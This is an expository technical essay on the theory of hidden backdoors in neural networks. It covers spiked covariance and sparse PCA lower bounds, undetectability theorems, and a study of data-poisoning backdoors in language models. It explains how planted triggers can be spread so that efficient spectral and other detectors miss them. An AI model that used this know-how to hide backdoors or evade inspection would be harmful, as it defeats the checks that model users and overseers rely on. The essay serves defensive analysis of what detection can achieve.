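The theory of hidden backdoors starts from a simple statistical model. Take a layer with d inputs and n hidden units, and treat each unit's weights as a vector yᵢ with d entries. In a clean layer, suppose these vectors are independent draws from the Gaussian distribution N(0, I), which has variance 1 in every direction. In a backdoored layer, they come from

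N(0, I + θvvᵀ),

where v is a direction of length 1 and θ > 0 is the strength of the spike. The variance is now 1 + θ along v and still 1 in every perpendicular direction. This is the spiked covariance model. In the sparse version, at most k of the d entries of v are nonzero, as for a sticker that covers only a few pixels.

The defender can compute the sample covariance matrix

Σ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢyᵢᵀ = WᵀW/n,

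where the yᵢ are the rows of W. Its eigenvectors are the right singular vectors of W, so searching them for a trigger is the same as principal component analysis of the units' weights.

Suppose n = d = 10,000, k = 20 and θ = 0.3. Anyone who knows v can confirm the backdoor by measuring the variance along v. In a clean layer, this variance would be about 1, with a standard deviation of √(2/n) ≈ 0.014. In the backdoored layer, it is about 1.3, which is 21 standard deviations higher.

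A defender who doesn't know v has to search for it, and the top eigenvector doesn't help. It points in the direction of greatest variance, and in 10,000 dimensions some directions have a large variance purely by chance. With as many units as inputs, the greatest chance variance is about 4, and a direction with a variance of 1.3 doesn't stand out because thousands of others have larger variances by chance. The threshold for a visible eigenvalue, explained earlier for semicircle noise, is θ = √(d/n) in this model, or 1 in the example.

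Knowing that v is sparse should help, because noise is less likely to produce a large deviation among only the directions with 20 nonzero entries. If a search covers N candidates, the largest deviation due to chance grows roughly as √(log N/n). Here log N is about k log d, so a spike stronger than about √(k log d/n) should stand out. But an exhaustive search would have to cover about 4 × 10⁶¹ ways to choose 20 inputs out of 10,000.

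A much faster test checks the variance of one input at a time. If v is spread evenly over its k inputs, each has a variance of 1 + θ/k, or 1.015 in the example. That is about one standard deviation above the normal value of 1, while the highest of 10,000 clean inputs will be nearly four standard deviations above it by chance. For the trigger's inputs to stand out, θ/k has to exceed about √(log d/n), so θ has to exceed about √(k² log d/n), which is √k times the spike strength that the slower test requires.

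### The price of limited computation

Berthet and Rigollet (2013), in *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, give strong reasons to think that no test is both as sensitive as the first and as fast as the second. (PCA is principal component analysis.) They prove that √(k log d/n) is, up to a constant factor, the weakest spike that any test can reliably detect, however long it runs. They then replace the exhaustive search with a related optimisation problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The resulting test detects spikes of about √(k² log d/n) or stronger. They show that no polynomial-time test can improve on that scaling, provided that a problem called planted clique is hard.

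In the planted clique problem, a coin toss decides whether each pair of points in a network is connected. Someone may then have chosen a group of points and connected every pair within it. If the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of points, researchers know of no polynomial-time method for detecting it, and most believe that none exists. This assumption is unproven, and proving it would also prove that P ≠ NP.

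| What the defender does | Weakest detectable spike, ignoring constants | With n = d = 10,000 and k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks a direction already known | √(1/n) | 0.01 |
| Searches every sparse direction | √(k log d/n) | 0.14 |
| Runs the best efficient sparse test | √(k² log d/n) | 0.61 |
| Looks at the top eigenvalue | √(d/n) | 1 |

A spike of 0.3 falls between the second and third rows, so the weights contain enough information to detect it, but no known efficient method can do so. If the trigger covers four times as many inputs, the threshold for unlimited computation doubles and the threshold for efficient tests quadruples. The last column only illustrates these relationships. The constants in Berthet and Rigollet's guarantees, 15 and 23, are too large for either guarantee to apply to a layer of this size.

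The same gap affects a defender who wants to recover the trigger. *Statistical and computational trade-offs in estimation of sparse principal components* (2014) proves that polynomial-time methods cannot estimate the sparse direction as accurately as methods with unlimited computation can. The proof relies on a weaker assumption, that identifying the whole planted group is hard.

### From hidden spikes to undetectable backdoors

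Cryptographers call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing. This covers every efficient test, including those that nobody has invented yet. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, proved the first theorems of this kind. Three papers from 2026 try to extend them to deeper networks: *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, by Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues; *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, by Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues; and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa.

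| Result | Networks it covers | What the defender may use | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box theorem | Any model | Answers to inputs of the defender's choice | Proof, if secure digital signatures exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box theorems | Models built on random features, including ReLU networks with one hidden layer | All weights and the training data | Proof, under hardness assumptions (sparse PCA for the ReLU networks) |
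| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers that end in fully connected ReLU layers | All weights, the data distribution and the attack method | Proof, if sparse PCA is hard |
| Eggen and colleagues | ResNet-18 and vision transformers | All weights and the strength of the spike, but no clean model for comparison | Conjecture |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed, random first layer and restrictions on the rest | The complete model | Proof of undetectability without a hardness assumption |

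Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors in classifiers can't be detected, but they state their conclusion more broadly than their proofs support. Their black-box theorem doesn't limit what can be found by analyzing the weights, and Eggen and colleagues point out that someone who can read the weights would easily discover that backdoor. The white-box theorems cover networks whose hidden weights are random, so the distribution of clean weights is known exactly, whereas nobody knows the distribution of weights in a trained network.

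An undetectable backdoor is also not necessarily powerful. Bogdanov and colleagues note that in one of the white-box constructions, someone without the secret can efficiently find inputs that mislead the model at least as well as the backdoor does.

### Pretrained image classifiers

Because the real distribution of clean models is unknown, Choudhary and colleagues define their own. They start with an ordinary trained classifier and treat copies of it with a calibrated amount of Gaussian noise in some of the weights as the clean models. They prove that, if the classifier is confident enough on most inputs, this noise almost never changes its predictions. Telling a backdoored copy from a clean one is then at least as hard as detecting a sparse spike. Knowing the original weights exactly doesn't help a defender, because subtracting them leaves either noise or noise with a hidden spike.

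They also built the backdoors for three architectures on three datasets and measured their effect on accuracy. The attack success rate averaged between 61% and 99.6%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.4 points for the vision transformers, but by 5.9 to 9.1 points for the two convolutional networks. A buyer who knew the original classifier's accuracy would notice a loss of nine points without any spectral analysis. The noise that disguises the backdoor lowered accuracy by no more than 0.2 points on its own, so the backdoor itself caused nearly all of the loss.

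Three existing detectors did little better than chance on these models. The gap between their true and false positive rates averaged 0.12, where 1 would be perfect. But all three use trigger inversion, so the experiments do not test a spectral method, and the case against spectral methods depends on the theorem.

In the theorem, Choudhary and colleagues allow k to be as large as √d, the value they use in their experiments, whereas Berthet and Rigollet's result covers k only up to d^0.49. At k = √d, the efficient threshold √(k² log d/n) becomes √(d log d/n), where n is now the number of altered units. This is higher than √(d/n), where the top eigenvalue starts to stand out. A spike between the two can therefore satisfy the theorem's condition and still be visible to a defender who subtracts the original weights and computes a single eigenvalue. This problem disappears for sparser directions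 in large enough layers, but the experiments use k = √d, so an ordinary eigenvalue test would be worth running on their models.

The guarantee is also asymptotic. The defender's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, but the proof gives no rate, so it doesn't bound that advantage for a layer of 512 units. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that some algorithms for sparse PCA are faster than exhaustive search, which makes the guarantee weaker than those of ordinary cryptography.

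Eggen and colleagues raise a different objection, that training would not naturally produce the noisy reference models. The proof still holds, but it only rules out distinguishing a noisy model with a backdoor from a noisy model without one, so a defender might still be able to distinguish a noisy model from an ordinary one. If honest suppliers have no reason to add Gaussian noise to selected units, a defender with a trusted reference model could refuse any model that contains it. Some of the refused models might be harmless, but the loss would be small if few honest suppliers add such noise.

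### A conjecture about trained weights

Eggen and colleagues avoid the artificial reference by comparing the backdoored model with the one training would have produced without the backdoor. They conjecture, but do not prove, that for suitable settings no practical test can tell the two apart, because ordinary features already give trained weights strong directions that resemble a planted spike.

The conjecture applies only to defenders who cannot train or obtain a clean reference model, such as customers who have outsourced the training.

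In 16 tests on photographs and medical images, the backdoored models gave the attacker's answer for between 85% and 100% of triggered inputs. But in nine of those tests, the same triggers also worked on clean models more than half the time. For vision transformers shown a car, for example, the trigger produced the answer "truck" 91% of the time before the attack and 95% after it. In such cases the planted change adds little to the trigger's effect, so failing to detect it matters less. The attacks lowered accuracy on inputs without the trigger by between zero and nine percentage points.

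### Backdoors hidden from unlimited computation

Bogdanov and colleagues' result is stronger in one respect, because their backdoor stays hidden even from a defender with unlimited computing power. They prove that the complete descriptions of honest and backdoored models have almost the same probability distribution. They measure the difference by total variation distance, which is the most that any detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, the distance is about √(m/n), apart from constants and logarithms. For a colour image of 3,072 numbers compressed to 30, that is roughly 0.1. Eigenvalues and singular values are functions of the weights, so no spectral test can exceed this limit.

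This also proves that an attacker can hide a backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy. The backdoored model's expected accuracy differs from the honest model's by at most the same distance, so if the distance is 0.01 and the honest model's expected accuracy is 99%, the backdoored model's is at least 98%.

The conditions are strict, though. The first layer must be a random Gaussian matrix that training never changes, the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, and the remaining layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The planted behaviour is also unusual, because a secret change to the input leaves the output almost the same when it ought to differ. This could let an altered input pass as the original. A stop-sign sticker, by contrast, is a small change to the input that causes a large change in the output. Only the claim that outsiders cannot find equally good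 changes depends on a hardness assumption, namely that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve.

### Backdoors that come only from poisoned data

All these attackers control more than the training labels. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker needs this extra control for one kind of secrecy, in which the model uses a rule that nobody else can work out to decide whether an input contains a trigger.

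If an attacker installs a rule only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too, by running the same training procedure to obtain an equally accurate copy. Conversely, poisoning can't install a rule that is too hard for any efficient method to learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. With an easy rule, the attack success rate and the accuracy of the defender's copy rose together, and with a cryptographically hard one, both stayed at chance.

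The theorem is about reconstructing a rule, not detecting a backdoor. It also assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which someone inspecting a newly downloaded file won't have. It is more useful after an attack is discovered, when logs contain some triggered inputs and the defender wants to block the rest.

Kaneko contrasts this with a result by Christiano and colleagues, which shows that an attacker who can choose the model's function directly can create backdoors that no defence can stop. Whether defence is possible therefore depends on what the attacker controls as well as what the defender can see.

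### Do the theorems cover bilinear layers?

None of the theorems about defenders who can read the weights covers bilinear layers. The black-box theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues does cover them, but it concerns a defender who cannot read the weights and so cannot compute an eigendecomposition.

The theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues does not apply to the simplest bilinear networks, because it requires the layers after the first to keep different inputs apart, and a bilinear layer without biases gives the same output for x and −x.

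The argument of Choudhary and colleagues comes closer to covering bilinear layers. Its hardness part concerns only the distribution of the weights, so it would hold equally for a bilinear layer's matrices W and V. The other parts, which show that the noisy reference models are clean and that the backdoor works, rely on properties of the ReLU and would have to be proved again for products of two linear maps.

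If someone proved such a theorem, the exactness of the eigenvector method would offer no protection. Computing an interaction matrix and its eigenvectors takes polynomial time, so the method is one of the efficient tests that the theorem would rule out. The formula Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢᵀx)² would still describe the layer's output exactly, including its response to the trigger. But the trigger could be spread across many unremarkable eigenvectors, and a defender who did not already know it would have no efficient way to reconstruct it.
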